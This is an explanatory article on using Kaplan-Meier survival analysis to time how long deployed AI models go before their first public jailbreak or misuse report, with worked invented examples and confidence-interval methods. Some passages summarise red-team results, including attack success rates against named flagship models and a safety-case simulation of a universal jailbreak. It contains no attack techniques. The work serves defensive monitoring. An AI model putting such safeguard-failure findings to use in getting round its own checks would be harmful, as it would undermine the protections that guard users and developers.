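# Kaplan-Meier estimation of the time until a deployed AI model's first reported jailbreak or misuse

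## What is being timed, and why are most of the times incomplete?

The Kaplan-Meier estimator is a statistical method for estimating how long subjects go without some event when, for many of them, the event has not happened yet. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published it in 1958. Medical researchers use it to draw the staircase-shaped curves that show what share of patients are still alive one or five years after treatment, and engineers use it to estimate how long machine parts last. It can also be applied to AI models. The subjects are then publicly available models, time is measured from release, and the event is the first public report that somebody got past a model's safeguards or used it to do harm.

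A deployed model is an AI model that people outside its developer can use, through a service such as a chat website or by downloading its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Developers commonly train such models to refuse certain requests, and some also add filters. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. It may work for one request and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more strictly, as a jailbreak that turns any question into an input that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would.

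Misuse is something else again. It means that someone actually used a model to do or prepare harm. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak has shown that the safeguards can fail but has misused nothing, while a fraudster whose requests never met a refusal has misused the model without any jailbreak. (The "misuse attempt" of Clymer and colleagues is much narrower: a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.)

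The first report is the earliest public, dated record that a given model was jailbroken or misused. Each model has at most one, and a jailbreak that its finder keeps private does not count. The time to a first report therefore depends on how weak the safeguards are, how hard people tried to get around them, and whether they made the result public.

T is the time from a model's release to its first report of a jailbreak or misuse. The survival function, S(t) = Pr(T > t), is the probability that a model has had no report by time t after release. If 100 models come out on the same day and 70 have no report six months later, S(6 months) is 0.70.

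The hazard at time t is the rate at which models with no report before t get their first one. Suppose 70 of 100 models have had no report by the start of the seventh month, and 7 of them get their first report during that month. The hazard for that month is 7 in 70, or 10%. The other 30 models are left out because they have already had their first report.

Suppose a model is released on 1 September and nobody has reported a jailbreak or misuse by the time data collection stops on 1 December. We know only that T, the time until the first report, is longer than three months. Statisticians call this right-censoring because the true time lies to the right of the last observation on a timeline. The observation is still usable, provided that the analysis doesn't count it as a report at three months or assume that no report will ever come.

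### Two ways to get it wrong

Four invented models are enough to show what goes wrong when one ignores this.

| Invented model | Time since release | First report |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 months | at 2 months |
| B | 12 months | at 6 months |
| C | 18 months | none so far |
| D | 1 week | none so far |

Averaging only the finished times underestimates the average for the group, because it includes only the models whose first reports came quickly. A and B took 2 and 6 months, which average to 4 months. C has already gone 18 months without a report, so even if C and D both had their first reports tomorrow, the average over all four would be about six and a half months, and any further wait would raise it.

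The share of all models without a report is also a misleading estimate of survival, because it ignores how long each model has been out. Two of the four models have a report, which gives a surviving share of one half. But D has been out for only a week, so it doesn't belong in the denominator for six-month survival. Of the three models that have been out for at least six months, two had a report by then, so the surviving share is one third. The error also grows with the pace of releases. If a hundred new models were released this afternoon, the share with a report would drop from 50% to under 2%, even though no safeguards had improved.

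Many public models are too new to have a long history. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, collected the records of 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026 from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for downloadable models. Of these, 733,656, or 27%, dated from 1 September 2025 or later and so had at most about six months of history. Wu and colleagues were studying popularity, and they excluded the newer models because their downloads and likes had not had time to settle. A study of first reports would lose information by doing the same, because five months without a report is still evidence about the first five months. The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses this evidence by counting each model only for as long as someone has watched it.

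### Which models belong in the count

Most of the times are incomplete only if most deployed models have no reported jailbreak or misuse, and that depends on which models one counts.

If every model on the public hubs is counted, it is very plausible that most of the times are incomplete. Hugging Face's *Models* page lists 3,192,960 models, and most of them are hardly used. *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026), an overview by the analyst firm theCUBE Research, reports that 85.6% of the models on the hub had never reached 200 downloads by August, while 1.5% of the repositories received 99.2% of the downloads. Wu and colleagues excluded young and very small repositories, and about 7% of those that remained had two or more likes.

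The exact figures may be unreliable. In the spring, Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of models had under 200 downloads. New uploads cannot explain the rise to 85.6%, because the share would be only around 59% even if every repository added between January and August had stayed under 200. The two counts must use different methods. Hugging Face also attributed 49.6% of all downloads to the top 200 models, whereas *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributed 49.6% to 2,875 models out of 1.88 million. The matching percentages may come from the same source, with an error in copying. In both versions, well under 1% of models account for about half of the downloads.

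Reports of jailbreaks or misuse are rarer than downloads. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, keeps a public database of published weaknesses called the *Language Model Security Database*. In September 2026 it listed 985 research findings covering 1,119 evaluated models. Even if all of those models were on Hugging Face and each had a reported jailbreak, they would make up only about one in 2,850 of the models hosted there. The database is surely incomplete, but even if it missed many models with reported jailbreaks, they would still be a small share of the total.

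A large part of the hub has no safeguards to test, so the lack of reported jailbreaks is not good evidence that safeguards work. The most downloaded models are often small components. theCUBE Research gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It is an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and it cannot answer a harmful request. Other models have uploaders who advertise that the refusals have been removed. Three of the thirty models on the first page of Hugging Face's trending list have "uncensored" in their names. These models can be misused, but a jailbreak is meaningless for them, and it makes no sense to keep them in the at-risk set (the models still under observation and without an event) as long-term survivors.

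If any claimed jailbreak counts as the event, most of the times are complete for flagship chat models, the ones that big developers sell under their own names. Cisco, the network-equipment company, attacked a group of proprietary flagships and found none that resisted every attack. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% of the time against GPT-5.4, both since superseded. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time, respectively. Publishing these results counts as a report, so every model in the group had its event by the publication date at the latest. A survival curve for flagships under this definition would drop to zero, leaving very little to estimate.

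The time to a first report also depends on how strictly the event is defined and who judges it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) had five AI models from different developers grade the same 6,840 attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most lenient, judged 20.0% of the responses harmful, while GPT-6 Astra Pro judged 66.5% harmful. The study counted a jailbreak as confirmed only when at least four of the five agreed. A first report that meets this standard will come later than one that consists of a screenshot, and some models may not have one yet. Requiring a universal jailbreak or documented misuse would make the date later still.

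A sensible population for a study of safeguards is therefore smaller than the whole hub but larger than the flagships. It includes models that can produce harmful content, came with safeguards, and have at least some real use. Downloads are the usual measure of use, but *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, lists reasons to distrust them. Automated pipelines and bots inflate the totals, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to many users counts as one download. The survey still found that the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads, so a rough minimum number of downloads is probably workable. It should be based on what was known at or near release. Otherwise, a famous jailbreak could make a model popular enough to enter the study, and the event being timed would affect which models are included.

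### What the estimate is for

A developer who knew how the hazard changes after release could decide how long to keep extra staff watching a new model. Monitoring should be heaviest in the first month if first reports cluster there, but a hazard that stays flat for a year would give no reason to wind the team down after a month. Separate curves for models with different safeguards would also allow a comparison of those safeguards in the field, but only if attackers tried equally hard against both groups, which is a strong assumption.

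Planning a response is the use that developers have explained least. The 2025 paper by Clymer and colleagues helps here by setting out a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. Its hypothetical developer tests the safeguards before release, keeps paying a red team (people hired to break them) afterwards, and promises to fix the deployment within one month if the risk is heading for the threshold.

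Clymer and colleagues tested whether responding to a jailbreak within a month is fast enough by simulating many deployments in which novices begin misuse attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. The risk rises gradually because a novice needs time to make progress even with an unrestricted model. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough only if the developer learns of the jailbreak within two months of its appearance.

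The three-month figure is an illustration and is too uncertain to plan around. The paper calls its model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and describes the one-month response as arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak becomes famous. The paper accepts that a one-month response would be too slow for a kind of harm that takes only days to carry out.

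The simulation uses an assumed time for the universal jailbreak's arrival. A survival curve for universal jailbreaks, with time measured from release, could be used to estimate this time, or at least when the public hears of one. A developer could then estimate how likely the three-month clock is to start in the first quarter after launch, and budget for it.

Nobody appears to have published a Kaplan-Meier curve of the calendar time until a deployed model's first reported jailbreak or misuse. Published survival analyses of jailbreaks measure time in other units. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, drew Kaplan-Meier curves for three small models and measured time in repeats of an identical request, up to ten. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts the strategies an attacker has tried, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) counts attempts.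 *Time-To-Inconsistency* counts turns of conversation, and its event is an inconsistent answer rather than a jailbreak.

Converting attempts into days requires knowing how often people attack a given model. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. On average, a model that receives a thousand attempts a day will last about a day before one succeeds, while a model with the same safeguards that receives one attempt a month will last about 83 years.

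## How does the Kaplan-Meier estimator use models with no report yet?

The Kaplan-Meier estimator divides the time since deployment into short stretches, estimates the chance of getting through each stretch without a report, and multiplies those chances together. A model with a short history counts only in the early stretches.

In *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958), Kaplan and Meier estimate the share of items that last two years, using two batches on test. A batch of 100 starts at the beginning of 1955; 70 fail in the first year and 15 more in the second. A batch of 1,000 starts at the beginning of 1956, and 750 fail by the end of that year, when the test stops. The older batch alone gives an estimate of 15%. The younger batch was followed for only one year, so it can't contain any two-year survivors, but it is a much better guide to the first year. Across both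 batches, 280 of 1,100 items (25.5%) lasted one year. Of the 30 items followed into a second year, half survived it. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is therefore half of 25.5%, or about 12.7%. Throwing out the 250 younger items that were still working would leave 15 survivors among 850, or under 2%, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd.

Kaplan and Meier came to the problem separately. Meier had read an old study of how long cancer patients live, and Kaplan was working at Bell Telephone Laboratories on the lifetimes of vacuum tubes in undersea telephone cables. According to *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* (Stalpers and Kaplan, 2018; the second author is a namesake), both sent manuscripts to the same journal, which recommended a joint paper, and they took four years to reconcile their approaches. An actuarial writer named Böhmer had already proposed the same estimate in 1912,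 but later writers overlooked it.

### The formula

Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times since release at which at least one model had its first report. A model with no report by t₂ must have got past t₁, and then past t₂ as well:

Pr(T > t₂) = Pr(T > t₁) × Pr(T > t₂ | T > t₁)

The vertical bar means "given that". Repeating this step for each event time up to t turns S(t) into a product of conditional probabilities, and each of these is easy to estimate. If n models are in the at-risk set just before an event time and d of them have their event then, the estimated chance of getting past that time is (n − d)/n, or 1 − d/n. Nothing happens between event times, so those stretches contribute a factor of 1. The estimate, written with a hat to distinguish it from the true S(t), is

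Ŝ(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₖ/nₖ)

where tₖ is the last event time up to and including t. Kaplan and Meier called this the product-limit estimate. A model that leaves observation without a report adds no factor of its own. It counts in n at every event time before it leaves, and in none afterwards.

### Twelve invented models

Suppose a researcher follows 12 models. Four get a first report, on days 2, 9, 30 and 75 after release. Observation of the other eight ends on days 20, 45, 60, 90, 120, 200, 300 and 365 without a report.

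| Day | What happens | At-risk set | Factor | Ŝ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | first report | 12 | 11/12 | 0.917 |
| 9 | first report | 11 | 10/11 | 0.833 |
| 20 | observation ends | 10 | none | 0.833 |
| 30 | first report | 9 | 8/9 | 0.741 |
| 45 | observation ends | 8 | none | 0.741 |
| 60 | observation ends | 7 | none | 0.741 |
| 75 | first report | 6 | 5/6 | 0.617 |
| 90 to 365 | observation ends for five models | 5, falling to 1 | none | 0.617 |

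The steps get bigger as the at-risk set shrinks. One report lowers the curve by about 8 percentage points on day 2 and by more than 12 on day 75.

By day 75 the estimated share of models with a report is 1 − 0.617, or 38.3%. The raw share, 4 in 12 or 33.3%, is lower because it assumes that the models last observed on days 20, 45 and 60 had no report by day 75. Dropping those three gives 4 in 9, or 44.4%, which is too high because a recently released model is dropped only if it has no report. The model with a report on day 2, for example, is counted even if it came out only a week before data collection ended.

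An analyst can legitimately drop young models by keeping only those released at least 75 days before the end of the study, whether or not they have a report. The six-month calculation for models A to D in the previous section used the same approach. Kaplan and Meier call the result the reduced-sample estimate. It requires knowing how long each model could have been observed, including the models with a report, and it discards all the information the young models could provide about the early weeks.

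Having many new releases in the dataset distorts the raw share but not the Kaplan-Meier estimate. If we add 100 models released yesterday, the curve doesn't change, because none of them is still in the at-risk set on day 2. In *The Kaplan-Meier Estimator as a Sum over Units*, Tichy (2025) proves this for any units whose observation ends before the first event.

Short follow-up has also made real results look better than they were. In 1894, the surgeon William Halsted reported on his first fifty breast cancer patients, of whom 19 had died, a crude survival rate of 62%. Some of the fifty had had surgery only weeks before. Stalpers and Kaplan reanalysed the cases with the Kaplan-Meier method and estimated that 41% survived more than three years.

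A simulation is a cleaner check because the true median is known. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, generated 1,000 event times with a true median of 25 and a censoring rate of about 31%. The Kaplan-Meier median was 25.09. Discarding the censored cases gave a median of 22.06.

The estimated median is the first time at which the curve falls to one half or lower. The curve for the 12-model dataset stops at 0.617, so the estimate is only that the median exceeds 365 days. The median among the four models with a report is 19.5 days, but saying that the typical model lasts under three weeks would describe the full group very poorly.

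The flat stretch after day 75 also does not mean that 61.7% of models will never have a report. Kaplan and Meier give the example of a sample in which half die within a day and the other half are still alive after 1,000 days. The result to publish is 50% survival at 1,000 days, not 50% survival forever. When the longest observation ends without an event, they leave the curve undefined beyond that point, except that it must lie between zero and its last value. *On the Role of Volterra Integral Equations* (Strawderman and Baer, 2023) compares two other conventions, one that drops the curve to zero and one that extends it flat. For deployed models, the sensible choice is to stop drawing the curve at day 365.

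### Why this curve and not another?

The Kaplan-Meier curve is the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate of S(t). A curve's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed data. "Nonparametric" means that every possible survival curve is a candidate, with no assumption that the hazard is constant or follows any other pattern.

A model with a report on day 30 contributes the size of the candidate curve's drop that day. A model whose observation ended on day 45 without a report contributes the curve's height at day 45, which is the probability of going more than 45 days without a report. A drop at a time when no model had a report either lowers the heights that censored models contribute or leaves less probability for the drops at the times of real reports. The best curve therefore drops only at the times of reports.

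It remains to choose their sizes. Let h₁ to h₄ be the chances that an at-risk model gets its report at each of the four event times. Multiplying the contributions of all 12 models gives

h₁(1 − h₁)¹¹ × h₂(1 − h₂)¹⁰ × h₃(1 − h₃)⁸ × h₄(1 − h₄)⁵

Each h appears in only one part of this product, so each part can be maximised separately. The last part describes one report among six models. It is largest at h₄ = 1/6, where it equals 0.067, compared with 0.059 at h₄ = 0.1 and 0.050 at h₄ = 0.3. In general, each part is largest at h = d/n, which gives the Kaplan-Meier formula. This derivation leaves out any information in the censoring itself, which is justified only if models leave observation for reasons unrelated to their risk.

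### What the estimate assumes about unreported models

In *The Two Sample Problem with Censored Data* (1967), Bradley Efron gave another way to compute the Kaplan-Meier curve, called redistribution to the right. It is slower, but it shows how the estimator accounts for event times that nobody observed. The procedure starts by giving every subject equal weight. When observation of a subject ends without an event, the procedure divides its weight equally among all the subjects with longer times. Therneau (2023), in *Brier scores and the redistribute-to-the-right algorithm*, compares this to dividing an estate equally among the remaining relatives.

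Give each of the 12 models a weight of 1. The reports on days 2 and 9 each use up a weight of 1, and then the transfers begin:

| Day observation ends | Weight passed on | Models that share it | Weight of each afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 9 | 1.111 |
| 45 | 1.111 | 7 | 1.270 |
| 60 | 1.270 | 6 | 1.481 |

The report on day 30 counts as 1.111 reports and the one on day 75 as 1.481. The four reports have a total weight of 4.593, and dividing that by 12 gives the Kaplan-Meier figure of 38.3%.

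The extra 0.593 comes from the three models that left before day 75. Tichy shows how to divide it among them by giving each censored unit the Kaplan-Meier curve of the units that remain after it. Nine models remained after day 20, and their curve falls to 8/9 × 5/6 = 0.741 by day 75. The estimator therefore treats the model that left on day 20 as having a 25.9% chance of a report by day 75. The models that left on days 45 and 60 each have a 1 in 6 chance, or 16.7%. The three chances add up to 0.593.

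The estimate therefore assumes that a model that leaves observation without a report is as likely to get one later as models still under observation at the same age. It does not assume that the model is safe or that a report is imminent. Therneau warns that the estimate will be biased if the subjects who leave differ systematically from the rest. If the day-20 model left because almost nobody used it, a 25.9% chance of a report by day 75 is probably too high.

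Each weight is also 1 divided by the estimated probability that a model without a report is still under observation at that time. On day 75 that probability is 0.675 (9/10 × 7/8 × 6/7), so each remaining model has a weight of 1.481 and counts as about one and a half models. Strawderman and Baer prove that weighting each event in this way always reproduces the Kaplan-Meier curve up to the last observation.

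After day 300 only one model is left, and the procedure has given it a weight of 7.41 out of 12. The right-hand side of the curve therefore depends on that model alone. If it got its first report on day 364, the curve would drop from 0.617 to zero.

### Reports and departures on the same day

Sometimes one model gets its first report at the same age at which observation of another ends. By convention, the report is treated as coming first, so the other model still counts in the at-risk set. If the model that left on day 20 had instead left on day 30, the at-risk set for the day-30 report would contain 10 models and the curve would fall to 0.750. If that model were removed before the report was counted, the curve would fall to 0.741.

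Kaplan and Meier justify counting deaths before losses on the grounds that people inspect a group, count the deaths, and only then lose contact with some of the survivors. This order also suits deployed models. If a developer takes a model offline on the day somebody publishes a jailbreak for it, the report counts as the event because the withdrawal came too late to prevent it.

Several first reports at the same age need no special treatment. Developers often release a family of models on one day, and a single paper may then report jailbreaks for all of them. If three of ten at-risk models have their first report at the same age, the estimator multiplies the survival estimate by 7/10. Counting the reports one after another gives 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8, which is also 7/10.

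A common software shortcut estimates the chance of staying under observation by counting departures as events and events as departures. Therneau points out that this gives wrong values when an event and a departure happen at the same time, because the swap also reverses the order in which they are handled.

### Models released before tracking began

Anyone who starts tracking jailbreak reports will want to include models that are already out. Suppose a model was 40 days old without a report when tracking began, and it still had none by day 150. Its first 40 days should not count as evidence of survival, because if it had had a report on day 10, it would never have entered the study.

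The estimator handles left truncation, or late entry, by changing the at-risk set and keeping the formula the same. According to Alligon and colleagues, a subject is at risk at a given time if it has already entered the study, has had no event, and has not been censored. Kaplan and Meier had also allowed for late entry, by treating each arrival as a negative loss.

Adding the 40-day-old model to the dataset raises the number at risk on day 75 from 6 to 7 and leaves the numbers on days 2, 9 and 30 unchanged. The curve then ends at 0.635. Counting the model as at risk from day 0 would wrongly add it to the three earlier at-risk sets too, and the curve would end at 0.653. The error is small for one model, but it always raises the curve and grows with the number of late entrants. In the simulation by Alligon and colleagues, 42.4% of subjects had their event before they could enter, and ignoring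 this made survival look clearly better than it was.

The same mistake once made Academy Award winners appear to live almost four years longer than less successful actors. Winners had to live long enough to win, and the analysis had credited those years to winning. A reanalysis found no significant difference. A study of AI models would repeat the error if it included models only after they reached, say, 10,000 downloads but counted their time from release. *Penalized regression for left-truncated and right-censored survival data* describes the medical equivalent, in which patients become eligible only after a genomic test, so anyone who dies before the test is missing from the data. A model that reaches the download threshold 100 days after release should join the at-risk set on day 100.

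Adjusting the at-risk set for late entry cannot recover information about the time before the earliest entry. If every model in a tracker was at least 30 days old on entry, the data contain nothing about the first 30 days. The curve still starts at 1, but it estimates survival among models that had already lasted 30 days without a report. Similarly, when volunteers join a health study as adults, the standard estimate applies to people free of the disease at the earliest age of entry (*Efficient Cumulative Incidence Estimation in Biobank Studies*, 2026). *Sporadic, late-onset, and multistage diseases* filled in the missing early part with a fitted mathematical model, which means assuming a shape for the hazard where there are no observations.

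Old jailbreak reports are often still online, so a researcher can search for them and include models that had a report before tracking began, which many patient registries can't do for their patients. If the search is equally thorough for old and new models, all of them can enter at day 0, which removes the truncation. That condition is hard to meet because posts disappear and early reports on obscure models are the hardest to find.

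### Is the hazard rising or falling?

It is hard to read the hazard off a survival curve, because each drop depends on how high the curve already is. The Nelson-Aalen estimator, named after Wayne Nelson and Odd Aalen, is better suited to this. It estimates the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up from release to time t, by summing the fractions d/n instead of multiplying the factors 1 − d/n:

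Ĥ(t) = d₁/n₁ + d₂/n₂ + … + dₖ/nₖ

For the 12 models, the cumulative hazard by day 75 is 1/12 + 1/11 + 1/9 + 1/6, or 0.452. It can exceed 1 over a long enough period, so it is not a probability. Raising e to the power of −0.452 converts it into a survival estimate of 0.636, slightly higher than the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 0.617. The gap narrows as the at-risk sets get larger.

The slope of the cumulative hazard is the hazard. It rises by 0.174 in the first nine days, or about 0.019 a day, and by 0.278 over the next 66 days, or about 0.004 a day. In a large dataset this pattern would be a reason to monitor heavily in the first couple of weeks, but with four events it could easily be chance. The flat line after day 75 is even weaker evidence, because it is based on five models at first and one by the end.

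### Comparing two groups

Suppose six of the 12 models had an extra filter and six did not. Three of the models without the filter had reports, on days 2, 9 and 30, and observation of the other three ended on days 60, 120 and 300. One filtered model had a report, on day 75, and observation of the other five ended on days 20, 45, 90, 200 and 365. The filtered models had fewer reports, which seems to favour the filter.

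The log-rank test, which Nathan Mantel proposed in 1966, measures how unlikely the observed difference between two groups would be if both had the same hazard at every age. At each event time, the expected number of reports in a group is the total number of reports at that time multiplied by the group's share of the at-risk set.

| Day | At risk without filter | At risk with filter | Expected reports without filter | Observed reports without filter |
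|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 0.455 | 1 |
| 30 | 4 | 5 | 0.444 | 1 |
| 75 | 2 | 4 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.732 | 3 |

The unfiltered models had 3 reports, compared with the 1.73 expected if both groups had equal hazards. The test divides the difference, 1.27, by its standard deviation. When one report occurs at a time, the variance at each event time is the product of the two groups' shares of the at-risk set. These variances add up to 0.967, so the standard deviation is 0.983 and the ratio is 1.29. If the filter made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in five, so the data are compatible with either a useful or a useless filter.

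The log-rank test gives every report the same weight, whether it comes in the first week or the tenth month. This works well when one group's hazard is higher throughout. But if a filter blocks easy attacks in the first month and then fails more often than other filters once attackers have learned how it works, the early and late differences cancel out and the test can miss them. The simplest way to catch this is to plot both curves before testing.

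Comparisons are also harder when one group has been deployed for much less time, as is usual when the newer models have the newer safeguards. Efron devised redistribution while working on this problem. A rival test compared every pair of subjects across the two groups and scored a draw when censoring made it unclear which had lasted longer. Efron constructed a case in which a subject from either group was equally likely to outlast one from the other. Nearly twice as many of the decided pairs still favoured one group as the other, only because of when observation ended. The log-rank test remains valid when the two groups are censored at different rates, if their hazards are equal. If the hazards cross, its result also depends on how long each group was followed, so a year-old safeguard and a month-old one should be compared over their first month only.

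## How precise is the curve when few models have had an event?

The curve for the 12 invented models ends at 0.617 and is based on only four reports. Another 12 models with the same hazard could easily have had two reports, or seven. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true survival probability.

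### Greenwood's formula

Most software still builds the interval from a variance formula that the statistician Major Greenwood published in 1926. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is a product, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each event time. If d of n at-risk models have their report at that time, the variance of the term is approximately d/(n(n − d)). Adding these up gives the variance of the logarithm, and multiplying by Ŝ(t)² converts it into the variance of the estimate itself:

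Var(Ŝ(t)) ≈ Ŝ(t)² × [d₁/(n₁(n₁ − d₁)) + … + dₖ/(nₖ(nₖ − dₖ))]

For the 12 models, the terms in the brackets are 1/(12 × 11), 1/(11 × 10), 1/(9 × 8) and 1/(6 × 5), which add up to 0.0639. Multiplying by 0.617² gives a variance of 0.0243, so the standard error is 0.156. More than half of the variance comes from the report on day 75, because only six models were still at risk by then.

The plain 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.31 to 0.92. On day 2, when the estimate is 0.917 and the standard error is 0.080, the same formula gives an interval from 0.76 to 1.07, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Capping the upper limit at 1 removes the impossible values but doesn't correct the lower limit.

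The log-log interval avoids this by adding the margin of error to log(−log Ŝ(t)) and converting the limits back, which is the same as raising the estimate to a power. On day 75, the square root of 0.0639 is 0.253. Dividing it by 0.482, the absolute value of log 0.617, gives 0.524, and e raised to 1.96 × 0.524 is 2.79. The limits are therefore 0.617 to the power 2.79, or 0.26, and 0.617 to the power 1/2.79, or 0.84. Limits calculated this way always stay between 0 and 1, and here the interval extends further below the estimate than above it.

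The difference between plain and log-log confidence intervals matters most when events are rare. Shah (2026), in *Linear versus Log-Log Confidence Intervals for Kaplan-Meier Survival Estimates*, used a dummy trial dataset with three deaths among 254 people. Estimated survival in one group was 0.988 on day 12. The plain interval ran from 0.965 to 1, where it was cut off, and the log-log interval ran from 0.919 to 0.998. The upper limit on the risk of death by that day was therefore 3.5% with the plain interval and about 8% with the log-log interval.

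The log-log interval is also supported by simulations. Nagashima, Noma and colleagues (2020) tested several intervals in *Sample size calculations for single-arm survival studies*, using samples of 25, 50 and 100 and a target error rate of 5%. The log-log interval came closest to the target overall, while the plain interval's error rate ranged from about 1% to about 10%. But the log-log interval did worse in some cases where true survival was 0.9, and survival is likely to be near that level in a tracker with few reports.

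### When no model has had a report

If no model has had a report, every term in Greenwood's sum is zero and the plain interval has no width. The log-log interval is undefined because it requires the logarithm of zero. *Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint* (Fay, Mateja and Grieco, 2026) gives an example from a vaccine experiment on catfish. All 20 fish given one vaccine survived exposure to a parasite, and all 20 unvaccinated fish died. The standard method's confidence interval for the difference in survival ran from 1 to 1, which implies no uncertainty despite a sample of only 40 fish.

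An exact bound is easy to calculate when every model has the same follow-up. Suppose a researcher watches 30 models for six months and finds no reports. If the true probability of a report within six months is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, which is the 95% upper bound on p. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of models, which gives 10%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

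Follow-up is rarely equal, though. If only ten of the 30 models have been out for six months and the other 20 for three, the beta product confidence procedure still applies. In Fay and Brittain's *Beta Product Confidence Procedure Confidence Intervals and Discrete Data*, the 95% interval for survival runs from 0.398 to 1 when four subjects are at risk and none has had an event. The lower limit is 0.025^(1/4), which uses 0.025 instead of 0.05 because the interval is two-sided. With no events, the bound depends only on the number still at risk, so for the ten older models the one-sided 95% upper bound on the six-month event probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

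The 20 younger models do not affect this bound. All the risk might fall after the third month, which is beyond the time they have been observed, and a bound without assumptions has to allow for that. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* describes a method that leads to the same conclusion. It replaces the sample size with an "effective" one, which equals the number still at risk when there have been no events.

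An analyst who assumes a constant hazard can use all 30 models. Together they have 120 model-months without a report, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the hazard of 3/120, or 2.5% a month. The upper limit on the chance of a report within six months is then about 14%, compared with 26% without the assumption. But if attackers need several months to learn how to get around a new safeguard, the hazard isn't constant and 14% is too low.

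### What to report when the median is out of reach

Once some models have had a report, the beta product procedure represents survival past each event time as a random proportion and multiplies these proportions together. For the lower limit, it includes one more factor to allow for another report immediately afterwards among the models still at risk. The interval therefore widens as models leave observation. Fay and colleagues point out that Greenwood's variance changes only when the curve steps down.

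| Day | Ŝ | Models still observed afterwards | Log-log interval | Beta product interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.741 | 8 | 0.39 to 0.91 | 0.40 to 0.94 |
| 90 | 0.617 | 4 | 0.26 to 0.84 | 0.22 to 0.89 |
| 180 | 0.617 | 3 | 0.26 to 0.84 | 0.17 to 0.89 |
| 360 | 0.617 | 1 | 0.26 to 0.84 | 0.02 to 0.89 |

On day 360 the log-log interval is as narrow as it was on day 90, although only one model is left. The beta product interval reflects the uncertainty better, because one model provides almost no information about how low the true curve might be. The beta product procedure tends to give intervals that are wider than necessary. In the simulations that Fay and colleagues ran to compare two groups, its error rate was always below the target, usually well below.

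Medical papers would give the median for the 12 models as "not reached". A more useful summary is Ŝ at a few horizons fixed in advance, such as 30 and 90 days, each with its interval and the number of models at risk. Plots in medical journals often leave out the interval. *Proposals on Kaplan–Meier plots in medical research* (Morris, Jarvis and colleagues, 2019) looked at 50 trials from four leading journals. Forty-seven of the plots gave the numbers at risk, but only five showed any confidence interval.

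*Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* (Zabor, Pennell and Patil, 2026) suggests considering whether to cut off the plot where fewer than about five subjects remain at risk. For the 12 models, the plot would then stop at day 90 rather than day 365.

Each of these 95% intervals has 95% coverage only at its own horizon, so the chance that they all contain the true curve at once is lower. In a simulation in *Confidence bands in survival analysis* with 200 subjects per run, the 95% intervals contained the whole true curve in 38.8% of runs. Claims about the entire curve require a simultaneous confidence band, which is wider.

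The restricted mean survival time is another summary that doesn't need the median. It is the average time without a report up to a chosen horizon, and it equals the area under the curve up to that point. For the first 90 days, the area is

(2 × 1) + (7 × 0.917) + (21 × 0.833) + (45 × 0.741) + (15 × 0.617) = 68.5 days

On average, a model goes an estimated 68.5 of its first 90 days without a report. The standard error is 9.7 days, which gives a rough 95% interval of 49 to 88 days. That is still wide, but this average depends less on the later days, when few models are still under observation. The day-75 report contributes about 3% of its variance, because it affects only the last 15 days. The 90-day horizon needs to be fixed beforehand and stated with the result, since 68.5 days out of 365 would mean something different.

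Fitting a smooth curve can also make a small dataset more usable. *Cancer patient survival can be parametrized to improve trial precision* drew groups of 20 to 100 patients from larger trials. The nonparametric 12-month estimates for overall survival were uninformative in 20–40% of trial arms. A Weibull curve, whose hazard can rise, fall or stay constant but can't change direction, still gave intervals. Cancer researchers have decades of data to check such a shape against, but nobody has that for jailbreak reports, so a fitted curve should at most accompany the Kaplan-Meier one.

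### Does a flat tail mean that some models will never have a report?

The flat stretch after day 75 doesn't settle whether some models are safe for good. Medical statisticians face a similar question when a treatment may cure some patients outright. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, describe the usual tool, the mixture cure model:

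S(t) = (1 − p) + p × Sᵤ(t)

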